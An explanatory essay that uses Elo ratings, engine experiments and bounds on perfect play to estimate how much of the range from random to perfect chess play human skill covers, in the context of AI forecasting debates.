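# How much of the range from random to perfect play human ability covers

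## What is being measured and how a rating measures it

In a game of skill such as chess, playing strength ranges from picking moves at random to never making a mistake, and every human player falls somewhere in between. A champion beats a beginner almost every time, but people disagree about how much of the full range the gap between them covers. The disagreement comes mostly from people who forecast artificial intelligence, because machines might cross a narrow human range quickly.

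Two drawings show opposing views of how wide the range of human intelligence is. In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, the two humans side by side, and the line continuing far to the right. He contrasts it with a drawing he attributes to other academics, which spaces the same figures evenly and puts Einstein a long way from the village idiot. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, reproduces both drawings and leans towards the wide human range. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to resolve the disagreement.

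The two sides measure different things. Yudkowsky compares brain designs, and by that measure the step from chimpanzee to village idiot is much larger than the step from village idiot to Einstein. AI Impacts agrees that human brains are extremely similar, but it measures performance on tasks and finds that the human range is large compared with the range below it. It explicitly leaves aside how far the scale extends above the human range. Going further requires a numerical scale, and there is no agreed unit for general intelligence.

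*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is "not objectively good at chess", only good for a human, because computers play far better. But whether Carlsen is near the bottom or the top of the possible range also depends on how far he is from random play, which the paper does not measure.

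### The Elo formula

The unit comes from the physicist Arpad Elo, whose rating system the United States Chess Federation took up in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts their expected score, meaning the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the usual formula for the expected score E is

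E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal players have D = 0, which gives E = 1/2. For a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The table compares the formula's results for four gaps with the official conversion table in the World Chess Federation's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023).

| Rating gap D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds | FIDE table |
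|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.640 | 1.78 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.760 | 3.16 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.909 | 10 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 100 to 1 | 1.00 |

The last column differs from the formula because it is based on a slightly different curve. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumed that a player's performances are normally distributed around an average, and the official table still matches his. The formula above uses the logistic curve. The choice hardly matters for players of similar strength, but at a gap of 800 points the weaker player is expected to score one point in a hundred games under the formula and none under the table.

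Real results at such gaps are scarce. In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Friedel (2025) cites 199 games, counted by the chess statistician Jeff Sonas, in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%. Every gap exceeded 600 points, so the formula predicts at least 96.9% and the official table at least 98%. The formula is closer, but it probably still overestimates the favourites' score somewhat, since many of the gaps must have been well over 600 points.

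### Why only differences count

Rearranging the formula shows what a rating is. The odds in a player's favour are E/(1 − E), and

E / (1 − E) = 10^(D/400), so D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

A rating gap is therefore 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so adding points to the gap multiplies the odds. If Ann is rated 400 points above Bob and Bob 400 above Carla, the odds are 10 to 1 for Ann against Bob and for Bob against Carla, and 100 to 1 for Ann against Carla.

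A simple model shows why skill might behave like this. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, treats a contest as a series of small tests. Suppose the first player passes each test with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. If both pass or both fail, play goes on; the contest ends when one passes and the other fails. On any test, the first player wins the contest with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the second with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the odds are 6 to 1. This equals the first player's odds of passing a test (9 to 1) divided by the second's (1.5 to 1). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so each player's skill can be expressed as one number, and only the difference between the two numbers affects the odds. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (2022) calls this property translation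 invariance.

The zero point is a convention. Elo followed chess tradition in setting the level of a strong club player at 2000, and left enough room below that to keep anyone's rating from going negative. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. Elo wrote that it is "only differences on the scale that have real significance". A 2800 player is not twice as good as a 1400 player, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

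Dividing one rating difference by another, however, gives a meaningful fraction, such as "this gap is 40% of that gap", because a shift of the zero point cancels in the subtraction and a change of unit cancels in the division. The fraction does depend on the decision to measure in log-odds. Log-odds add as distances on a line should, so two 1,000-point gaps make one 2,000-point gap. With raw odds, the 2,000-point gap (100,000 to 1) would count as 316 times the 1,000-point gap (316 to 1) instead of twice.

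The size of a point also depends on what counts as one game. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* describes "deca-chess", in which whoever wins more of ten chess games wins the contest. The better player wins more reliably than in a single game, so the same players spread over more rating points. This is a good reason not to compare raw point totals between chess and Go. It matters less for the fraction of the range that humans cover, because the stretching cancels out if every small step in skill stretches by about the same factor.

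A harder problem is that a match in which one player wins every game gives no finite rating gap. E is then 1 and the odds are infinite, so FIDE enters a notional 800 points. This means that games between a champion and a random player can never measure the gap between them. The gap can only be estimated through a chain of intermediate players, each close enough to the next that the stronger one sometimes loses, by adding up the gaps between neighbors. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) points out that this sum equals the direct gap between the strongest and weakest players only when the Elo model holds exactly. In the paper's experiments with game-playing programs, the two figures differed.

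### How a rating moves after a game

Ratings start as guesses and results correct them. After a game with actual score S (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), the rule is

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where K sets how fast the number moves. Suppose a 1500 player beats a 1700 player and K is 20 for both. The winner had an expected score of 0.24 and gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points; the loser drops by 15.2. A draw would have earned the weaker player 5.2 points, and a defeat would have cost 4.8. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. An underrated player keeps beating expectation and keeps climbing until results and predictions agree.

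When both players have the same K, one gains as many points as the other loses. If everyone in a closed group improved by the same amount overnight, the improvement would not change their ratings.

### The distances on the line

Five points on the rating line are enough to state the question exactly. R is the rating of the random player, which picks uniformly among the legal moves. B is the rating of a specified weak human player, usually a beginner. C is the rating of the strongest human, and M is the rating of the best machine. P is the rating of perfect play, which never worsens the result a player can get against a faultless opponent. The numbers on this line are invented.

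```
R   B               C     M             P
|---|---------------|-----|-------------|
0   200             1000  1300          2000
```

| Term | Formula | Value on this line |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | P − R | 2,000 |
| Human band | C − B | 800 |
| Human share | (C − B) / (P − R) | 40% |
| Headroom | P − C | 1,000 |
| Superhuman margin | M − C | 300 |

Here the human band is four times as wide as the distance below it, as AI Impacts would expect, but half of the full range lies above the champion. The human share can be small for two unrelated reasons: headroom may be large, or a beginner may already be far above random play. The superhuman margin does not affect the share. It changes whenever somebody builds a better program, whereas headroom changes only when the best human's level changes.

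The human band has precedents. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) describes how the Hungarian author László Mérő measured what he called the depth of a game. He counted the steps from a typical adult beginner to the world champion, where each step is a gap at which the stronger player scores 75% (about 200 rating points). Cauwet and colleagues subtract the rating of a naive player from that of the strongest player. Both measures rank games by the range of skill people have reached, but neither measures the full range possible, so neither gives the fraction that humans cover.

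Cauwet and colleagues also show that such a measure works badly if any player may join the ladder. A chain of ratings measures skill only if its members are trying to win by playing well. Go programs could instead each spell out a serial number with their first stones, read the opponent's number, and resign if their own is higher. Each program would then almost always beat the next one. With serial numbers of b binary digits, the ladder would have 2^b rungs, even though none of the programs could play Go.

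### Which human

The choice of B, where the human band starts, can change the answer more than any refinement of the formula. On the same invented line, suppose a newcomer who has just heard the rules and never played would rate 100, and the median active player rates 500. The human share is then 45% if the band starts at the newcomer, 40% if it starts at the beginner, and 25% if it starts at the median player.

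A band that starts with people who have never played covers nearly all of humanity, but its lower edge falls towards random play almost by definition because, as AI Impacts observes, on most tasks some people cannot perform at all. The share then depends almost entirely on how far the best players fall short of perfect play. The median active player is a better guide to what ordinary practice achieves, but that median depends heavily on who is counted. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400, and most casual players never enter a rated tournament.

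The usual compromise for the bottom of the human band is a beginner, someone who knows the rules and has played a little. AI Impacts puts a chess beginner at about 800, while the University at Buffalo notes put an adult beginner at 600, so any stated share of the range should include the beginner rating used. The top of the band is easier to set because it is the rating of one person, the strongest player at the time. That player has usually trained since childhood, so the band reflects differences in both talent and practice, which a rating cannot separate.

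### What an engine is

A chess engine is a program that plays chess. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) describes the two parts that nearly all engines share. One is the search, which tries each legal move, then each reply, then each reply to that, and works backwards from the resulting positions, assuming that both sides choose what is best for them. A search that followed every line to the end of the game would play perfectly. This is impossible in chess because there are about 35 legal moves per position and about 80 single moves in a game, so the tree of possible games has something like 10^123 branches.

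So the engine stops early and uses its second part, the evaluation, to estimate who stands better without looking further. A crude evaluation just counts material, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. This count can easily be wrong. If the search stops just after a queen has captured a pawn, the count shows a pawn won, even when the next move loses the queen. Engines therefore keep searching through captures until the position settles. The better ones also use far subtler evaluations, but these are still estimates.

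A chess engine can be far stronger than any human and still make many errors. Stockfish's developers describe version 18 of their engine, the leading free one, as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. The next version, released in 2026, gained up to 44 rating points on it and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening position with colours exchanged. A perfect player cannot lose a pair, because playing both sides of any opening without error scores at least one point out of two. Both versions lost pairs, so neither plays perfectly.

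An engine can still mark the upper end of the range if the direction of the error is known. Perfect play is at least as strong as the best engine, so using M in place of P can only shorten the full range and raise the human share. On the invented line, the share would be 800/1,300, or 62%, instead of 40%. The engine therefore gives an upper limit on the human share, and estimates of P can lower that limit.

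### The order of the measurement

1. Find the rating of the random player, through a chain of very weak opponents.
2. Estimate the rating of perfect play in chess, starting from engines.
3. Try the same method on games for which computers have worked out perfect play exactly.
4. Put people and machines from different years and player pools (sets of players who mostly play one another) on one scale.
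5. Test whether the chain of ratings holds, or whether A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.
6. Measure the gaps a second way, by the handicap, such as a removed chess piece or extra Go stones, that makes an unequal game even.
7. Calculate the human share for chess, with Go beside it.
8. Ask how far the result carries over to general ability, and what it supports in forecasts of the superhuman margin.

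## Setting the lower end: the rating of random play

A random player would score only about one point in 32 million games against a champion rated 3,000 points higher, far too few to measure the gap directly. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of language models on games and other tasks, had the same problem. Its models lost every game to the weakest setting of Stockfish, so the paper gave them no rating on an outside scale.

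### Building a ladder

In *Standard candles*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a user called sje proposed a way to build the chain of intermediate players. A tester would make a strong engine play random moves just often enough to lower its rating by 100 points, and check the drop over more than 1,000 games. The tester would then weaken the new version in the same way, and continue until every move was random.

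Suppose the ladder has 15 links of 200 points, 3,000 in all. The stronger player in each link has an expected score E of 0.76. If there are no draws, the standard error of a link (the typical size of its chance error, in rating points) after n games is

173.7 / √(n × E × (1 − E))

where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Here that comes to about 407/√n. Chance errors in separate links partly cancel, so the error of the sum is √15, or 3.9, times that of one link.

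| Games per link | Games in all | Standard error of one link | Standard error of the 15-link sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 41 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 13 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 150,000 | 4 | 16 |

With 1,000 games per link, the total is therefore accurate to within about 100 points either way. Spreading the same 15,000 games over seven longer links, of about 430 points each, would reduce the error from 50 points to 37, but longer links depend more on the formula being right in lopsided matches. If the formula overstates every link by 10 points, the 15-link total is 150 points too large, however many games the engines play.

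Computers play weak chess so fast that they can easily play enough games to make chance error small. In *Absolute ELO scale*, another TalkChess thread, the programmer Volker Annuss tested a program that moves at random unless it can give checkmate at once. Over 100,000 games, it scored 180.7 points above the random player, with a margin of error of 1.7. sje ran the same match over a million games, and the result (532,416 wins, 54,688 losses and 412,896 draws) also gives a difference of 180.7 points.

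Ionita (2016) opened the *Absolute ELO scale* thread by asking whether random play could serve as the zero of the scale. Another user, Kai Laskos, replied with results from eleven versions of the engine Andscacs, which played from 0% to 100% of their moves at random. Each version played 1,000 games against each of its neighbours, and the top version finished 2,853 points above the random player. The gaps between neighbours were very uneven. Going from 10% to 20% random moves lowered the rating by 598 points, while going from 30% to 40% lowered it by only 14. Chance cannot explain this, since 1,000 games between closely matched versions measure the gap to within about 11 points. The randomness setting may not have worked evenly.

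H.G. Muller, who writes chess engines, objected that a different chain of engines might give "a totally different rating". Contributors to *Standard candles* also suggested building a chain by limiting how many positions the engine examines, or by ranking all the legal moves and choosing lower-ranked ones more often. An engine that plays like a grandmaster and then gives away its queen does not play much like a weak player.

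### The Elo World tournament

The best-known figure for random play comes from Elo World, a tournament of weak chess programs that the computer scientist Tom Murphy VII published in 2019. It appeared at a joke conference, and chess programmers in a forum thread opened by Coulom (2019) disagreed about whether to take it seriously. But Murphy did run the tournament, using tens of thousands of hours of processor time.

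The paper lists 53 players. Many follow a single silly rule each. "Pacifist" avoids checkmates, checks and captures where it can, "huddle" gathers its pieces around its own king, and "alphabetical" plays whichever move comes first in the alphabet. The strongest are conventional engines, including Stockfish limited to a million positions per move. Even Stockfish's weakest setting easily beat all the rule-based players, so Murphy filled the gap with 15 versions of Stockfish that played some of their moves at random, from 1 in 1,024 to 63 in 64.

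To rate them, Murphy gave every player 1,000 points, sampled the same number of games (more than 400) for every pairing, shuffled the games and applied the usual update rule. He went through them 20 times with a shrinking K, repeated the procedure 19 times and took the median. The random player's rating was 439 and Stockfish's was 2,644. A later run, presented in a video, gave the widely quoted figures of 477 and about 2,708.

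### Why 477 is not a FIDE rating

The ratings of 477 and 2708 are on a separate scale from FIDE's. If they were FIDE ratings, Stockfish, at 2708, would be weaker than Magnus Carlsen, whose peak was 2882. All players started at 1000, and one player gained whatever the other lost, so the average stayed at 1000. The random player's 439 means only that it finished 561 points below the average of this field. Sixteen of the 53 players rated below it. Such weak entrants lower the field's average strength, which raises everyone else's rating, including the random player's.

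Only the gap between the random player and Stockfish can carry over to another scale. That gap was about 2,200 points in both runs, which is probably too small. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, reports that Stockfish's own tests rated its skill level 0 at about 1,320 and level 20 at 3,200 or more, a gap of at least 1,880 points. In Elo World, the same levels were rated 1,336 and 2,139, a gap of about 800. Murphy's Stockfish moved almost instantly at these levels, which explains some of the difference.

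Another likely cause is that the ratings had not finished spreading out from 1000. With K at 20, a win adds only 0.06 points to the favourite's rating when the players are 1,000 points apart, and 0.0002 when they are 2,000 apart. Murphy's repeated runs could all have stopped too early, even though they agreed to within 1–2%, because they used the same starting ratings and the same procedure.

Most of the difference between the two ladders seems to come from the lower end, which is the part that matters for rating random play. An engine that plays half its moves at random was 1,668 points below the full engine in Elo World and 1,735 below it in Laskos's test, which is close for different engines. The random player was a further 537 points down in Elo World and 1,117 in Laskos's test.

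Some of Murphy's entrants were also deterministic, so they always played the same move in the same position. Two such players repeat the same game for each choice of colours, so 400 games between them give no more information than two. Murphy noticed that ratings often changed considerably when he added players.

Putting 477 on FIDE's scale also gives absurd results for people. A beginner rated 600 would be only 123 points above random play and score 67% against it. Yet Blass, in *future of top engines*, reports scoring 4.5 out of 5 against a random player that had all its pieces, while Blass had only a king and one pawn. *LLM CHESS* (2025) offers a rough check with a much weaker player, the language model o3 on its low reasoning setting. It rates o3 at about 758 and reports a win/loss figure of at least 90% for it against a random player, whereas the expected score would be 83% if random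 play were worth 477. The error also affects estimates of perfect play that add a calculated gap to 477 and compare the total with Carlsen's rating.

### Other estimates

Laskos also matched the random player directly against a version of Andscacs that looks only one move ahead. The engine won 39,993 of 40,000 games and drew the other seven, which implies a rating gap of 1,623 ± 165 points. Laskos guessed that the engine would rate about 1200 on FIDE's scale, which would put random play near −420. Muller replied that the random player's score of 0.01% cannot give a reliable gap, because the result depends entirely on the shape of the rating curve at its far end.

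Two guesses from online discussions are based on impressions of very weak human players. The first is about 200 for terrible players who have played only a few games and around zero for random play, with a possible error of a couple of hundred points. The second is near −300 for random play. The person who made it had watched players stuck at a rating system's minimum of 100 and noticed that they still sometimes made good moves because they were trying to win. A third guess, of −500 to −2000, is based on a figure of −3500 for random play in Go, adjusted upward because chess has fewer legal moves.

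| Estimate | Random player's rating | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Elo World, 2019 paper | 439 | Field of 53 programs averaging 1000 |
| Elo World, later run | 477 | The same method with a later field |
| Laskos's ladder | −156 | Field of 11 versions of one engine, averaging 1000 |
| One-move engine | about −420 | Seven draws in 40,000 games, and a guess at the engine's FIDE rating |
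| Beginner comparison | about 0 | Impression of people who have played a few games |
| Rating-minimum comparison | about −300 | Impression of the weakest rated players |
| Go comparison | −500 to −2000 | Analogy with another game |

Neither Laskos's −156 nor Murphy's 439 is a FIDE rating, because both depend on setting the average at 1000. Some engine lists avoid this problem by defining the random player's rating as 0. On a scale like FIDE's, a value between 0 and −500 seems reasonable. The −420 estimate has the best evidence because it starts from a real match, but if the guess at the engine's strength is off by 300 points, the estimate will be too.

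### Accidental draws

A random player can score without playing well, because an engine with a winning position may still draw by repeating the position or by stalemate, where the opponent has no legal move but is not in check. Blass (2024), in *testing the random mover against small depths*, ran 500-game matches between a random player and engines with very shallow searches. Looking one move ahead, Caissa drew 75 games, Seer 15 and Clover one.

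Seer and Clover were rated only 11 points apart in a league that Blass ran among weakened engines. But the random player's results put it 727 points below Seer and 1,200 below Clover. The Clover figure depends on a single draw, but the random player drew 15 games against Seer, and that difference is too large to be luck. The more often an engine accidentally draws games it should have won, the smaller the measured gap between it and the random player. Caissa drew 15% of its games this way, so its measured gap could not exceed about 436 points.

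Faulty programs have a similar effect. Many very weak engines are weak because of bugs, and they sometimes make an illegal move or run out of time while winning. The Elo formula treats the points their opponents gain this way as evidence of skill. Muller once tried to rate the weakest engines in an amateur league and got ratings below zero. He thought they would have been several hundred points lower with enough opponents in between. In a 2019 post quoted by tpoppins in *Near-random movers*, he called all ratings in that region "totally off".

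A random player can draw with a perfect one, since any sequence of legal moves could come up by chance. The tiny but nonzero probability of this sets an upper bound on the distance from random to perfect play.

### Playing worse than random

A program that tries to play badly can rate lower than one that plays at random. One of Murphy's entrants, "worstfish", uses Stockfish to evaluate the position after each legal move, then picks the move that is best for the opponent. It finished 251 points below the random player. In a test by Laskos, a version of Andscacs built to choose bad moves lost 998 of 1,000 games against the random player and drew the other two, a gap of about 1,200 points. An earlier test had given a gap of only 455 points because the random player was faulty and sometimes lost on time or made illegal moves.

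A program designed to lose needs skill to do so reliably, because it has to recognise good moves to avoid them. A program that resigns on its first move would do even worse, with no knowledge of chess. Random play is therefore a convention, not the true bottom of the scale. It is a good convention because it requires no knowledge of the game and anyone defining it would define it the same way.

### Beginners and rating floors

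If random play is rated between −500 and 0, a beginner rated 600 to 800 would be 600 to 1,300 points above it. Even a 600-point gap gives the beginner an expected score of 97%. Most of that advantage probably comes from simple things, such as taking undefended pieces.

Official ratings do not go low enough to check this. The US Chess Federation allows no rating below 100, and FIDE's floor of 1400 is higher than most beginners will ever reach. The website Lichess allows random-move programs to play only unrated games, according to *What would be the rating of a random move generator?*, a thread on its forum. A floor also hides differences among the people who reach it. Someone whose results would justify −200 gets the same rating as someone whose results justify 100. Taking the weakest human from an official list would therefore set the bottom of the human band too high and make the band look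 narrower than it is.

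## Setting the upper end: the rating of perfect chess

Nobody has built a perfect chess player, so its rating, P, can only be estimated indirectly. Estimates range from about 3,600 to about 25,000, partly because of weak assumptions and partly because the word "perfect" leaves open much of how such a player would behave.

### More than one perfect player

From the starting position, the best result against a perfect opponent is almost certainly a draw, though no one has proved it. Even the weaker claim that White can at least draw is hard to prove, because having to move is sometimes a disadvantage. Blass illustrated this in the TalkChess thread *Chess is a Draw* with a symmetrical position of two kings and four pawns in which whoever must move loses.

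In a drawn position, several moves usually keep the draw, and any of them counts as perfect play. A perfect player that chose among them at random might start by pushing an edge pawn one square, then give up small advantages until its position was so bad that one more concession would lose. It would never lose a drawn position, but it would put so little pressure on Stockfish that it would hardly ever win.

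Its rating would then depend mostly on its opponents. If it won two games in a hundred and drew the rest, against either engines or grandmasters, its 51% score would put it 7 points above its opponents' average rating. It would rate 3,707 against engines averaging 3,700, and 2,707 against grandmasters averaging 2,700.

Exploitative play chooses whatever scores most against one fallible opponent. An exploitative player would make a losing move if it knew that Stockfish would miss the refutation. It would beat Stockfish far more often than the random-choosing perfect player does, but it would lose to that player if it made a losing move against it. A single rating cannot represent both results. If Stockfish always gave the same reply in the same position, an exploitative player could find one winning game and repeat it forever, which would make the rating gap infinite.

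A compromise is to let a strong engine choose only from the moves that keep the best obtainable result. The engine would never make a move that worsened that result, and it would still make the game difficult for its opponents. Nobody can compute the full list of such moves, but the player is well defined once the engine, hardware and thinking time are specified. These choices are arbitrary, and different ones might give a somewhat different rating.

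One way to define perfect play without relying on an engine's judgement is to use the best strategy for a version of chess in which every move has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being replaced by a random legal move. That strategy would prefer positions where a random move would hurt it little and hurt its opponent a lot, so it would rarely be indifferent between two moves. In ordinary chess, it would probably score better against engines than a random choice among drawing moves. But nobody can compute this strategy either, so P below means the rating of the restricted engine. Most published estimates do not specify a player.

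### Counting bounds

A calculation posted online in 2025 turns the random player's tiny chance of drawing with a perfect one into a limit on P. It assumes 35 legal moves in each position, only one of which keeps the draw, and a game of 40 moves by each player. The random player finds all 40 with probability (1/35)^40. A draw is worth half a point, so its expected score is at least

E = ½ × (1/35)^40 ≈ 10^(−62)

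and the rating gap is at most 400 × 62, or about 24,800 points. Adding Elo World's 477 for random play gives a ceiling of about 25,000. The low value for E is deliberate: most positions offer several moves that hold the draw, so the true gap must be much smaller.

Starting the calculation from a stronger player gives a tighter limit. Suppose a "sensible" player picks at random among three reasonable moves, at least one of which always keeps the draw. By the same calculation, perfect play is rated at most 7,750 points above this player. Magnus Carlsen, who peaked at 2882, is surely stronger than the sensible player, so P is at most about 10,600.

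Both limits depend heavily on game length. Every extra move adds 618 points to the first gap and 191 to the second. Games between computers on one server averaged 64 moves. Games in a recent final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for engines, averaged 81.7, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025).

| Moves by each player | Largest gap from random play | Largest gap from sensible play | Ceiling via Carlsen |
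|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24,800 | 7,750 | 10,600 |
| 64 | 39,600 | 12,300 | 15,200 |
| 81.7 | 50,600 | 15,700 | 18,600 |

Engines play on in level endgames, but this does not add thousands of points to the depth of chess. *God's Chess Rating* (Rutman, 2021) instead uses 20 possible moves and 20 turns, which would reduce the gap between random and perfect play to about 10,500 points.

A perfect opponent could also steer the sensible player into positions where the only saving move looks absurd, and a player who considers only three reasonable moves would never find it. The calculations establish that P is finite, but they are nearly useless as estimates of its value.

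### Extrapolating the draw rate

Strong players draw with one another more often than weak players do. If chess is a draw, two perfect players would draw every game, so the rating at which draws reach 100% might mark perfect play. Rutman plotted the draw rates of humans and engines against their ratings and fitted a straight line, which reaches 100% at 5,237. Rutman called this "a stab at a lower bound", because the real curve should flatten as it nears 100% and so reach it at a higher rating. Engine ratings had risen in a nearly straight line over time, and at that rate would reach 5,200 in 2059.

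Another extrapolation gave a rating of about 3,800, roughly 1,500 points lower than Rutman's. A reader called jbuczyna described it in a comment on a ChessBase article, Friedel (2026), *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* Around 2010, jbuczyna had extrapolated from the rise in draws between computers as their ratings and thinking time increased. In the comment, jbuczyna added that 3,700 may be more accurate. The comment includes no data, so it is hard to say why the two results differ so much, but jbuczyna used only engines, whereas Rutman also included humans.

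The weakness in both is that the draw rate depends on the opening as well as on strength. In May 2024 Stockfish played a match of fast games against Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, from the normal starting position. Jouni Uski reported in the thread *Chess is a Draw* that all 100 games were draws, and said that the two engines now play perfect chess from that position. Graham Laight, who had expected a ceiling well over 4,000 based on older charts of draw rates, wrote in the same thread that it now looked more like 3,700.

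The match doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A draw can contain errors if the opponent fails to exploit them, and a hundred draws in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% decisive games. When Stockfish won the 2026 TCEC final, which used openings chosen to favour one side, only 36 of the 100 games were draws. A line fitted to matches like the one with a hundred draws would reach a 100% draw rate at a rating below 3,800, while a line fitted to recent finals would show the draw rate falling as ratings rise.

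### Extrapolating search depth

In 2013 Ferreira published an experiment in which the engine Houdini 1.5a played 24,000 games against itself, looking between 6 and 20 half-moves (moves by one player) ahead. Ferreira estimated the 20-half-move version's rating at 2,894 by comparing it with grandmasters, and found that each extra half-move added about 66.3 rating points, measured against that version.

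If most games end within 80 half-moves, a search of that depth would play almost perfectly, and extending Ferreira's figure to it gives

2,894 + (80 − 20) × 66.3 ≈ 6,870

This estimate has the same problem as the counting bounds. With the game length of the TCEC final, 81.7 moves a side or about 163 half-moves, it would be 12,400.

The larger mistake is to assume that every half-move adds the same amount. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, reports matches between versions of Stockfish that search to neighbouring depths. The eighth half-move added 191 points, the eleventh 126, the fifteenth 67 and the eighteenth 52. From the eighth to the eighteenth, the gain shrank by an average of 12% per half-move. If it kept shrinking at that rate, all further depth would add only about 370 points, or 590 at the slower rate of the last three steps, about 8%. A curve with a longer tail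 would add more, but far less than the 4,000 points that the straight line adds.

The gains from faster hardware have also shrunk. *The New Chess World Champion* estimated that doubling an engine's speed was worth about 30 points in 2014, down from 50 ten years earlier. Once an engine searches deeply enough to hold most positions, searching deeper changes fewer results.

### The top-class argument

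A different approach starts from the best engine and asks how badly anyone could beat it. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out a simple version in 2018, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Suppose an engine makes a result-changing error on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves. It then errs about once every two games. Against a perfect opponent it draws the faultless half and, at worst, loses the rest, so it scores at least 25%. An expected score of 25% corresponds to a gap of

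400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) = 191 points

Felten rounded cautiously. If errors are independent, 60% of 50-move games contain none, and the engine scores 30%. Over 82 moves, only 44% of games would be faultless, and the score would drop to 22%. To score 25% in games that long, the engine would need an error rate below about 0.85% per move.

Kenneth Regan, who studies chess ratings at the University at Buffalo, used the 25% to define a "top-class" strategy in seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). A strategy is top-class if its expected score is at least 25% against every possible opponent. Regan thinks it plausible that the best current engines meet this standard on ordinary hardware with two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move, provided their choices are slightly randomised. Without the randomness, an opponent who knew the program could prepare a game in which it errs.

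If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated more than 191 points above it, which Regan rounds to 200. This puts the limit in the 3800s, and Regan gives 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. The argument needs no assumption about the number of moves in a game or the shape of a curve. It also covers exploitative play, since "every possible opponent" includes one who has studied Stockfish's weaknesses. Regan also estimates ceilings from the quality of individual moves, but these are less helpful here because that data becomes mostly noise above about 3,100.

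The argument then depends on whether Stockfish really would score 25%, which nobody can test against every possible opponent. Its error rate in ordinary games is a poor guide, because a perfect opponent who also chose difficult positions would provoke more errors than other engines do. Still, if chess is a draw with perfect play, the standard is not very demanding, because Stockfish could meet it by drawing half its games and losing the rest.

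Older versions of Stockfish give a partial check on Regan's view. In games with one minute per side plus a small increment, *Useful data* puts Stockfish 17 ahead of version 14, which is three years older, by 72 points from balanced openings and 164 from unbalanced ones. Those gaps imply scores of 40% and 28% for version 14, so it would pass the 25% test against this opponent. This gives Regan's view some support, but Stockfish 17 is only one opponent and far from the worst imaginable for version 14.

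### Friedel's ceiling of 4,000

Friedel reaches nearly the same number with less argument. Chess is a draw, and an engine that calculates deeply enough can hold any drawn position, so no opponent can beat it, however much computing power the opponent has. Friedel estimates that engines will reach this point at a rating of around 4,000 and concludes that no player will ever exceed that rating.

The reasoning supports a ceiling on ratings, but it does not show that the ceiling is 4,000, which Friedel offers as an estimate. Much of the article is a conversation in which ChatGPT tries to guess the reasoning. ChatGPT's graph of ratings levelling off at 4,000 is not evidence for that number, because Friedel had asked for a curve of that shape. The claim is also incomplete without a specific rating list, because several engines have already passed 4,000 on at least one list.

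### Felten's prediction of a plateau

In 2018 Felten estimated Stockfish's rating at about 3,400 and that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, at perhaps 3,500. Regan's research at the time suggested 3,600 for perfect play. Engines had been gaining about 50 points a year, so Felten expected their ratings to rise for only a couple more years and then probably "flatline".

Stockfish kept improving. In games of five seconds a side, *Useful data* shows version 15 (2022) rated 428 to 514 points above version 9 (early 2018), depending on the set of openings. Felten had allowed for 200 points of further improvement. Engines make many errors in such fast games, which leaves more room to improve, so the gain in slow games was probably smaller.

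Later releases improved almost as fast in the developers' own tests. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points on version 15, Stockfish 17 up to 46 on version 16, Stockfish 18 up to 46 on version 17 and Stockfish 19 up to 44 on version 18. The total is at most 186 points in a little over four years, not far below the earlier rate of 50 a year.

*The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a 2026 test by the hobbyist Kovaci, matched Stockfish 18 against Houdini 6, which had been the runner-up in a TCEC final in early 2018. Houdini had a hundred times as much thinking time and still lost by 65.5 to 34.5, a gap of about 111 points. With equal time the gap would very likely have exceeded 191, in which case one of the best engines of 2018 was not top-class. This was only one match of 100 games, but it is a reason not to assume that today's best engine must be close to perfect play.

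Some rating lists, however, show a plateau. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist testing site, rated Stockfish 18 at 3,803 and Stockfish 17 at 3,800, with a 5-point margin of error, and reported little progress since version 17 from strong openings. In an earlier tournament on the site, SCCT (2025), 93% of games were drawn and the top four engines finished within 12 points of one another.

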